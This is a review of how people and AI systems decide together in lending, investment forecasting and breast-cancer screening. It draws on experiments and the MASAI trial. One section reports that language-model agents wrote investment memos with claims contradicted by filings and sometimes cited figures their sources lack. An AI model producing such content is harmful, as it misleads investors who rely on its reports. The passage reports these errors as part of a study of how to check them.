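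Reasons can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it only gives one. Evaluators of new ideas have less to check an explanation against than loan officers do, which may partly explain why the two groups' results differ. An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer has other evidence to compare it with.

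A loan reviewer may not realise that she needs an explanation of an AI's decision. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether this gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate.

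This made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had led to the label, participants now had good grounds to discount the label, but if something else had, the certificate didn't address it. Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. They were willing to pay more, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter explained this reasoning to them.

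The Zhejiang officers faced the same problem when they learned that a borrower with a lawsuit was the plaintiff. That fact should change the decision a great deal if the AI rejected the loan because of the lawsuit, but hardly at all if it did so because of heavy debts. An officer who doesn't know the AI's reasons can count a good explanation in the borrower's favour even when it concerns something that didn't affect the AI's decision.

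### Why less detail can improve a decision

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tried nearly the opposite approach by giving reviewers less information about the AI's prediction. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them $0.10 for each correct decision. A correct decision meant approving a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refusing one that the borrower had not.

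The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five displays. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the AI's exact score, where a higher score meant that repayment was more likely. The other three groups learned only whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the group.

Grouping scores into bands discards information, so someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would decide no better with bands than with exact scores, and might decide worse. But bands can help people who give the AI too much or too little weight. Suppose that, given the details of a particular application, it should be approved if the AI's score is at least 60. A reviewer who doubts the AI may require a score of 75, and would then wrongly refuse the application if it scored between 60 and 75.

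Now suppose the screen shows only "above 60", so she has to make one decision for the whole band. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average score in the band is 80. That is high enough for her to approve, so she does, even when the hidden score is 65. The band combines scores she would have misjudged with scores she would have judged correctly.

The table extends this invented example to other reviewers, assuming that each treats a band as if it were its average score.

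| Reviewer | Lowest exact score she accepts | Errors when she sees the exact score | Errors when she sees "above 60" or "below 60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the AI correctly | 60 | None | None |
| Trusts it too much | 45 | Approves at 45–60 | None |
| Doubts it | 75 | Refuses at 60–75 | None |
| Doubts it strongly | 85 | Refuses at 60–85 | Refuses at 60–100 |

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much would approve a loan at a score of 50 if she saw the number. If she sees only "below 60", she refuses, because scores in that band average 30. The bands make decisions worse for a reviewer with very strong doubts about the AI, because the upper band's average of 80 does not persuade her. If the designer raised the cut-off to 70 for her, the upper band would average 85 and she would be wrong only on scores between 60 and 70, a better result than if she saw the exact score.

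In practice, the software can't adjust the cut-off to each file because it has no access to the reviewer's own assessment of the application. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that one rule is approximately optimal for everyone, which is to set the cut-off where a person with only the AI's score would be indifferent between approving and refusing.

To find that point, let G be the lender's gain from a loan that the borrower repays, B its loss from a bad loan, and p the probability of repayment. Approving is worth p·G − (1 − p)·B on average, and refusing is worth nothing. The two are equal when

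p = B / (B + G)

Participants in the experiment lost as much from a wrong approval as they gained from a right one, so the cut-off for approving a loan was a 50% chance of repayment. The bakery's bank lends only when the chance of default is below 10%, so its cut-off would be 90%. This implies that a bad loan costs it nine times what a good one earns, and that the experiment's cut-off would be too low for it.

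The rule works because a small change in the cut-off changes the message only for files close to it, where approving and refusing are about equally good. The change also makes each message slightly stronger or weaker, which affects how many reviewers follow it. The rule is therefore less accurate when many reviewers are close to changing their minds, or when those who follow the message have seen unusually strong or weak applications.

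Participants with the 50% cut-off did better than every other group. They were 4 percentage points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score, and they were 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. Participants with cut-offs at 30% or 70% did worse, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone.

The gains from AI help were nearly four times as large for men as for women, although both did about equally well without AI. People with less experience in the industry also gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from past decisions that giving each specialist a personal cut-off would add another 2.5 points of accuracy and would change the cut-off for about 45% of specialists. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a further experiment to test this prediction on 200 to 300 loan staff.

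However, participants' own readings of the applications added no useful information about repayment beyond the AI's score. The best possible policy was therefore to follow the AI every time, and the bands helped by bringing participants' decisions closer to the AI's. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between participants' accuracy and that of the best policy, so the full gap was about 10 points. The AI deciding alone would have been about 6 points more accurate than people with the best display.

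That would be a poor aim for a lender whose officers learn things in interviews. An officer who knows that a lawsuit has ended needs to see how far the application missed the bank's limit, and the message "below the cut-off" does not show this. Even without private information, bands do not always help. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from them in a fact-checking task with online participants.

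### Paying reviewers by repayment

Chan's main experiment tested how pay affects what reviewers choose to see. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real, interest-free $10,000 loans to two unemployed borrowers. The AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally.

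In the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 people online and randomly assign half of them to pay that depended on whether a loan was repaid. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, this half received a $1.00 bonus if the loan was repaid, while the others received a fixed $0.50.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely to ask for the scores, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when the experiment replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so evidently people had reasons for avoiding the explanation beyond saving themselves some reading.

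Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. A reviewer who learns that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman has to choose between earning her bonus and treating the borrower fairly, and she can avoid that choice by not looking at the explanation. When participants did see an explanation revealing that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6%. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people still followed the AI.

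The lender would count these overrides as mistakes in its accounts because they departed from the profit-maximising recommendation, even though a borrower whom the AI had marked down for her gender would see them as corrections. A bank that measures its reviewers only by repayment will therefore miss some of the harm it might want them to prevent.

Other participants could reduce the bonuses of people who had followed a biased recommendation, at a small cost to themselves. Altiorem reports that these penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the AI. An organisation that shows explanations only when reviewers click a button should not expect much credit for offering them if its reviewers don't click it.

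Participants reviewed real loans, but they had at most a dollar at stake and no manager or career to consider. A bank officer with a large bonus may have more reason to avoid looking, while one who expects an audit may have less.

### What a lender could change

The best display depends mainly on whether officers have useful information that the AI lacks. A lender can test this by asking officers for their view before they see the score, then checking whether those views predict who repays among applicants with the same score. If the views don't predict repayment, showing the score as two bands with a well-chosen cut-off will probably improve decisions, although letting the AI decide those loans might improve them more. If they do, officers need the exact score and the reasons for it. The software should show the reasons automatically, since the officers who most need them may not ask.

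Lenders could use the same test to set the permitted range of overrides. Costello and colleagues' results support a wider range for borrowers with few public records than for well-documented ones. When an officer wants to exceed the limit to win a customer, a manager responsible for both sales and losses could decide.

None of these experiments tested whether recording the reason for an override improves decisions. But a record would let a lender tell apart overrides that look the same in its loan data. The officer could note whether she had found a new fact about the borrower, noticed a contradiction in the AI's reasons, objected to a factor such as gender, or wanted the business. Lu recommends setting rules for when staff may override the AI and regularly reviewing how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

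Rewarding loan officers for repayment alone gives them no reason to avoid refusing good applicants. This is one argument for judging them on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approve, as the lender studied by Chen and colleagues now does. Chan's results suggest that any reward for repayment may also make officers less willing to look at how the AI reached its score.

The systems studied are old, which limits all this advice. Credit2B introduced its neural network in 2017, and Wang and colleagues' paper has a 2022 manuscript number, so their algorithm is probably at least four years old. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for an override to correct. A lender that uses a language model to write the explanations may also lose the most useful warning in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because fluent prose can hide a contradiction that would be obvious in a list of signals.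 The lender could test this by giving half of its officers the list and half the prose, much as Credit2B tested its slider with a software update, an email and a webinar.

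## Investment forecasts and bank advice by machines and people together

A loan officer can check with a court about a lawsuit, but nobody can check a share price forecast until the date it predicts. By then, an investor who relied on it may already have lost money. For researchers, share forecasts have the advantage that every one can eventually be compared with an actual price, whether or not anyone acted on it. Refused loans lack this kind of outcome, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

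### An AI stock analyst

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used this advantage to compare human analysts with an AI system that predicts share prices 12 months ahead. The final version appeared in 2024, but the forecasts end in 2018 and the AI is much simpler than today's language models. The 2022 draft explains the method in detail, though some of its percentages differ from the published ones.

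Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of what a share will cost in a year. For each of 820,099 target prices from 2001 to 2018, the AI made its own forecast for the same share on the same date. It used past returns, company accounts, industry data, economic indicators such as interest rates, and the tone of the company's filings. The researchers deliberately left out the analysts' forecasts.

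The AI trained on data from the three years before each forecast, or longer if those years included a falling market, and used only information that was public before the analyst's forecast. It averaged the results of three machine-learning methods that can capture complicated interactions between variables. This complexity mattered, because in the draft a simple linear method lost to the analysts 75.6% of the time, while the final system lost only 44.1% of the time.

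In the published version, the AI beat the analysts in 54.5% of forecasts, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). This lead is modest, and the measure counts narrow and wide wins equally. The researchers also used machine learning to remove predictable biases, such as optimism, from the analysts' forecasts. The corrected forecasts beat the AI 46.5% of the time, only one percentage point more often than the originals. The correction therefore closed about 22% of the gap to an even contest, compared with 69% in the draft. On the published figures, most of the AI's lead seems to come from handling information better.

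The draft also looked at the 7.3% of analysts who had been in the more accurate half in each of the previous five years. They beat the AI 49.9% of the time.

People still did better than the AI on small companies whose shares rarely trade, companies in financial distress, and companies facing fast-changing competition. They also did better on companies with mostly intangible assets, such as research and know-how, where soft information probably helps. The AI did better on companies that published a lot of information.

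The AI's lead over analysts shrank over time. In the draft, analysts beat the AI in 25.9% of forecasts in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010, their best year. This may be partly because analysts were getting better tools themselves. After satellite images of shops' car parks became available, analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was clear only at brokerages that were hiring AI staff.

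### Why the combination avoided extreme errors

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. This combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of forecasts, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. This is complementarity, but no person reviewed the model's forecasts or had the final say. The model learned from past results how much weight to give each analyst's forecast, so an analyst could contribute what she knew without being able to overrule a correct answer.

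The larger benefit was avoiding extreme errors. In the draft, an error counts as extreme if it is larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of forecasts and the AI in 12.4%, but both made them on the same forecast only 2.5% of the time. So when an analyst made an extreme error, the AI was closer to the truth about three times out of four.

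Suppose a share ends the year at $100, after an analyst predicted $160 and the AI $110. A combined forecast that gives the AI 70% of the weight would be $125, which cuts the analyst's error from $60 to $25. If the AI had predicted $160 and the analyst $110, the same weights would give $145, which cuts the AI's error only from $60 to $45. Unequal weights may explain why, in a published result reported by Maryland Smith Research, the combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors but only 40% of the AI's.

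An investment firm could use a large gap between the analyst's forecast and the AI's as an easy way to spot cases that someone should look at again. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a forecast is sound. When both the analyst and the AI had made extreme errors, the combined model in the draft avoided only 15.1% of them.

### Errors in reports that language models write

The AI analyst produced a number, but a language model can also write the report around it, with an argument, calculations and citations, so a reviewer has far more to check. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the best model answered 46.8% of financial research questions correctly, though the models tested, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tested 17 models on American company filings. Compared with reading one document, accuracy fell by 18.60% when models had to follow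 a company over several periods and by 14.35% when they had to compare companies, both of which are routine tasks for analysts.

Even a low error rate per claim can leave many memos with a mistake. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies. They split the memos into 77,272 financial claims and compared each with official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17–1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 36.94–41.11% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

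The average memo made about 54 claims. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a memo with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 54 claims, this gives a share of 47% to 62%. The actual share was lower, which suggests that errors cluster in some memos. Clustering helps a little, but spot checks are still weak protection. If a 54-claim memo contains one error, a reader who checks 10 random claims has a 19% chance of picking the claim with the error. Many of these errors would not change an investment decision, but the reader can't know that before finding them.

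In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 190 wrong answers to financial questions by their earliest cause. The answers came from an existing dataset of 357 answers by AI agents. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the answer. Another 16.8% used a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and only 1.1% had an arithmetic or accounting error. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

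One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer, and a reader would notice the error only by opening the filing and knowing which table to use. An agent can also cite a figure that its source does not contain, a fault related to the invented citations that have caused trouble in legal and consulting work.

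Asking another AI to check the answer helped only a little. Guan and colleagues compared an AI judge with their own system, FinVerify, in which a language model extracts the figures, then fixed rules compare them with the filings. FinVerify can also leave an answer undecided. The table is calculated from the counts and rates they report.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Undecided |
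|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 69 | 1 |
| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 135 | 67 |

FinVerify let through far fewer errors than the judge, but 23% of the answers it accepted were still wrong, and a person would have to check the 267 it did not accept. The comparison also gave FinVerify an advantage, because the judge could not open the underlying filing tables and the researchers had designed FinVerify's rules around the same 190 errors.

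Checking worked much better when the question was whether a figure matched a filing. FinVerify checked 600 answers about subtotals in financial statements against machine-readable filings. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong answers, accepted one and left one undecided. It also rejected 17 correct answers. An investment firm can therefore automate much of the checking of reported figures and keep its analysts' time for definitions and interpretation.

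### Forecasts of events the model has already seen

A forecast can give a false impression of skill even when its sources are perfect. Suppose a firm tests a language model by showing it company news from March 2021 and asking whether the share will rise. If the model's training data include articles from later in 2021, it may reproduce the outcome instead of predicting it, a problem called look-ahead bias. Cao and colleagues avoided this by retraining their AI for each period on data from before it, but a firm that buys access to a language model usually can't do that.

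A model that learned the outcome in training can still give sensible reasons for its forecast, so the report does not reveal the problem. Telling the model to ignore everything after March 2021 does not remove the later articles from its training data.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately how much of an outcome a model has memorised and how strongly it draws on that memory when forecasting, because the bias requires both. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) applies four tests to currency forecasts. One compares an older and a newer model over a period that only the newer one's training data cover. If the newer model does better mainly in that period, memory is a likely reason, although the model may simply be better. Another test builds a portfolio purely from what the model has memorised about past returns, to see whether its forecasts add anything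 beyond that.

The bias appears to be large. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests using an evaluation framework called FINSABER, in which much of language models' excess return vanished after correction for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that are still in business, which leaves out the worst investments.

The safest check is to record forecasts now and wait for the results, which takes a long time for 12-month forecasts. To have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 54.5% from luck at the usual 5% significance level, a firm would need roughly 970 independent forecasts. In practice it would need more, because shares tend to rise and fall together. By the time the results arrived, the firm would probably be using a newer model.

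### Advice from a banker with the final say

The analysts in Cao and colleagues' study made the AI's forecasts more accurate, even though no investor saw that a person had contributed. By contrast, in an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, bankers did not measurably improve the AI's advice, but customers followed it more when they knew a banker had been involved.

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with the bank on advice about personal loans, which its customers could fund as an investment. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, such as its size, interest rate and the borrower's income. On loans outside its training data, the AI correctly predicted default or repayment 73% of the time. It recommended investing when the expected payoff exceeded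 that of keeping the money.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed 10 loans from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating and could change both of their own answers. They did not see the AI's recommendation. This was meant to stop them from copying it. The bankers made the final decision and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

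Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). But there were too few bankers to establish that the two were equally good, and the result is compatible with anything from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

The bankers had little chance to add anything. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, never met the borrowers, and spent about ten minutes in total on the ten loans. The lending experiments suggest that a banker who could question a borrower might do better.

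### How customers responded

The researchers then offered 10 of the loans to customers visiting two branches. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and a lottery decided who would receive the actual result of one decision. Customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. One group received the AI's advice, and another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that the AI had contributed to it.

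For the second and third groups, the researchers used the bankers' most common advice on each loan. This reduced the effect of individual bankers' mistakes, so customers may have received better advice than a typical banker would have given. The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on 7 of the 10 loans, though they differed on two.

Among the 130 customers in the analysis, those who knew that a banker had worked with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those who received it from the AI alone. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, the first group followed it 79.2% of the time and the second 68.3%. The effect was 21.3 points for riskier loans and could not be distinguished from zero for safer ones.

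Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI. This makes it unlikely that customers followed the advice because they thought a banker and an AI complement each other.

In an online experiment, researchers gave 87 participants the same advice and told them all that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who believed a banker had worked with the AI still followed it more, by about 7 points after adjustment. Before learning who their adviser was, participants had guessed that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time, so high expectations of bankers' accuracy can't easily explain the result. Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to emotional trust, the comfort of relying on a person, especially among people who were unsure of their decisions. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because they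 measured emotional trust after the decisions and did not assign it at random.

### When more trust helps

A simple calculation shows what this extra trust is worth. Let a be the share of advice that is right, and r the share that customers follow. Assume that they follow right and wrong advice equally often. Since they can only invest or not invest, a customer who ignores wrong advice makes the right decision. The share of right decisions is then

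a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − r)

If r rises by Δ, the share of right decisions changes by Δ × (2a − 1). With Δ at 15.5 percentage points and advice that is right 70% of the time, customers make 6.2 more right decisions per 100. If the advice is right half the time, the extra trust doesn't change the number of right decisions. If it is right 40% of the time, customers make 3.1 fewer right decisions per 100.

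This counts decisions, not money. If an investor loses three times as much on a failed loan as they earn on a sound one, following advice to invest is profitable only when that advice is right more than 75% of the time.

Customers in the experiment earned more because of the extra trust. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 44.92% higher when customers knew a banker had worked with the AI. The exact figure deserves caution because the calculation uses logarithms, which give great weight to avoiding a near-total loss. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could lose customers money if the advice were poor. A more accurate AI might reduce the banker's effect, since customers may then trust the AI more on its own.

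In the online experiment, merely mentioning a banker made people follow the same advice more. A bank could therefore gain customers' trust through nominal review, by having bankers approve everything in a few seconds. Customers would bear the losses, and they cannot see how much work the banker did.

A bank that advertises human involvement should measure what its bankers add to the AI's advice. It can record the AI's recommendation, the banker's final advice and the customer's decision, then compare all three with the outcome once the loans mature. If the bankers' changes do not improve accuracy, the bank could give them more time or better information, or tell customers how often bankers change the AI's advice and how often those changes are right.

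## Breast-cancer screening with readers assigned by AI risk score

A breast-screening programme can measure its human reviewers' contribution more easily than a bank can, because it eventually finds out which women had cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). They can clear the scan, recall the woman for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

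The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 scans an hour they assume.

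Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could identify the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to the AI-based process. This was a cautious form of selective review, because every scan still had at least one human reader.

### A low-risk scan and a high-risk scan

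The AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.

Suppose a woman's scan scores 3. A radiologist with more than two years' experience sees the score, reads the images and clears the scan. The images carry no AI marks, because the AI marks suspicious spots only on scans that score 8 or more. If the woman had reported a lump, the radiologist could have recalled her whatever the score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, reported symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls from scans with one reader. The AI could not have prompted these recalls, because it analysed only the images.

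*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows a scan with an AI risk score of 10. The radiologists first read it without the AI's marks, then turned them on and saw a circle around a small mass, with a regional score of 84 out of 98. They recalled the woman, and further tests found a 5 mm invasive cancer that had not reached her lymph nodes. In Skåne, where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

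Lång and colleagues deliberately let readers see the risk score before deciding, to make use of its influence on their judgement, which other researchers try to remove. They expected the score to make readers less suspicious of low-risk scans, which would reduce false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones, which would reduce missed cancers.

The table shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

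| AI score | Readers per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Cases were much more concentrated here than in the invented bank example, where the riskiest fifth of the files held 60% of the errors. At 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading the lowest-scoring scans for each cancer they found. A programme might therefore want to let the AI clear these scans alone, but MASAI did not test that. The table includes only the cancers that readers found, and a low score may have made them more likely to miss one.

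### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues report the cancers found, false positives and readings for the whole trial. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the figures for interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, summarises those results.

| | AI-assigned readers | Standard double reading |
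|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women, and 76 of those recalls correspond to additional cancers. Nobody measured the radiologists' hours, but their reading time probably fell by less than 44%, because most of the dropped second readings were of scans with little to see.

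The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. They were supposed to recall women whose scans the AI ranked in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 in this category, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised recalls in the AI group by 35%. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision.

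Screening with AI detected 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers learned to work with the AI and trusted it more as tests on recalled women confirmed its findings. Chance may explain some of the increase. The tests gave readers quick feedback on women they had recalled, but none on women they had cleared.

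The trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't establish complementarity. The AI also both assigned the readers and marked suspicious spots, so the trial can't show how much each of these functions contributed.

Finding more cancers can also do harm if some of them would never have made the woman ill. Such harmless cancers are most likely to be in situ, meaning they have not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without it, but both groups had 3 of the lowest-grade ductal cancers, which are the least likely to progress. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI (31) than without it (40), although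 this difference could be due to chance.

### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

If a lone radiologist misses a cancer in a scan with a risk score of 3, the programme records a clear result. The error is discovered only if the woman finds a lump before her next appointment, which in Sweden is 18 months to two years away, or if the next scan shows it. By then the cancer may have spread. Counting the cancers found at screening can't reveal this harm, because a process could find more cancers in high-risk scans while missing more in low-risk ones. The trial's designers chose interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, as the main outcome because they include cancers that a second reader might have caught.

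The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with the new process. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The process passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit. The result is still compatible with an increase of about one interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

The trial shows that dropping most second readings, while adding the AI, did not cause a large increase in missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper, describes the 12% fall as nonsignificant, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' own caution that the trial was not powered to show superiority. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than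 100,000 women* (2026), therefore goes further than the data support when he calls the fall a clinically relevant improvement.

Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of readers' accuracy, because many were not visible at the earlier screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31.1%. If the same share applied in MASAI, even a reader who caught every visible sign would have prevented less than a third of the interval cancers.

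The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers with AI (80.5%) and 262 of 355 without it (73.8%), a statistically significant difference. But random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the 65 additional cancers in the AI group are ones that radiologists found earlier than they otherwise would have, or that would never have caused symptoms. The next screening round can help distinguish these, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI brought detection forward. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

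### Why experiments with wrong suggestions look worse

Laboratory experiments give more reason to worry about a lone reader with an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues wrote suggestions and presented them to radiologists as an AI's. Even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when a suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have taught readers to trust the system. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study's main limitation is that nobody read the scans without suggestions. Some of the difference in accuracy might therefore be because the scans with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

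A later experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, filled this gap. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these scans slightly less intently when using the AI.

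The AI's false alarms did no such damage. On 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one example, six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm without AI but only two did with it, even though the AI had marked three places. Its suspicion scores for these marks were only 35% and 10%, which may have reassured them. The greater danger is therefore an AI that gives no warning, as when a MASAI radiologist reads a scan that scored 3 and has no marks.

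The experiment was small, and every reader worked without AI first. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a screening programme. Such experiments measure what readers do when the AI is wrong, while MASAI's results also depend on how often it is wrong.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, gives figures that show why this matters. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, its average effect in points is

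13.4q − 4.8(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 26%. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, q must be above 42%. Any AI worth using in screening would exceed both thresholds, so it could badly mislead readers when it is wrong and still help them overall. But the calculation treats all errors as equal, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists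 could correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and few to both.

MASAI's better results do not refute this, because the trial did not test the AI alone. They show that a radiologist with AI can outperform an expensive human process that programmes already use. MASAI also differed in the kind of scan, the AI system and the way readers received its output. It used the AI to change both who read each scan and what they saw.

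The MASAI readers were also unusually well placed to resist bad suggestions, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small 2025 experiment, false alarms from AI reduced the share of readings rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers, but had no effect among very experienced ones. A programme with many junior readers can't assume it would match the Swedish results. The trial also used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine. However, two non-randomised studies cited in the European position paper found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, so the gain is probably not limited to the Swedish trial.

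Programmes can also prevent the AI from influencing radiologists' first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything. This keeps the radiologists' opinions independent of the AI, but it does not reduce the number of readings, as MASAI did.

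### Whether doctors lose skill

Regular use of AI might also make radiologists worse at reading without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI that points out adenomas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that when doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

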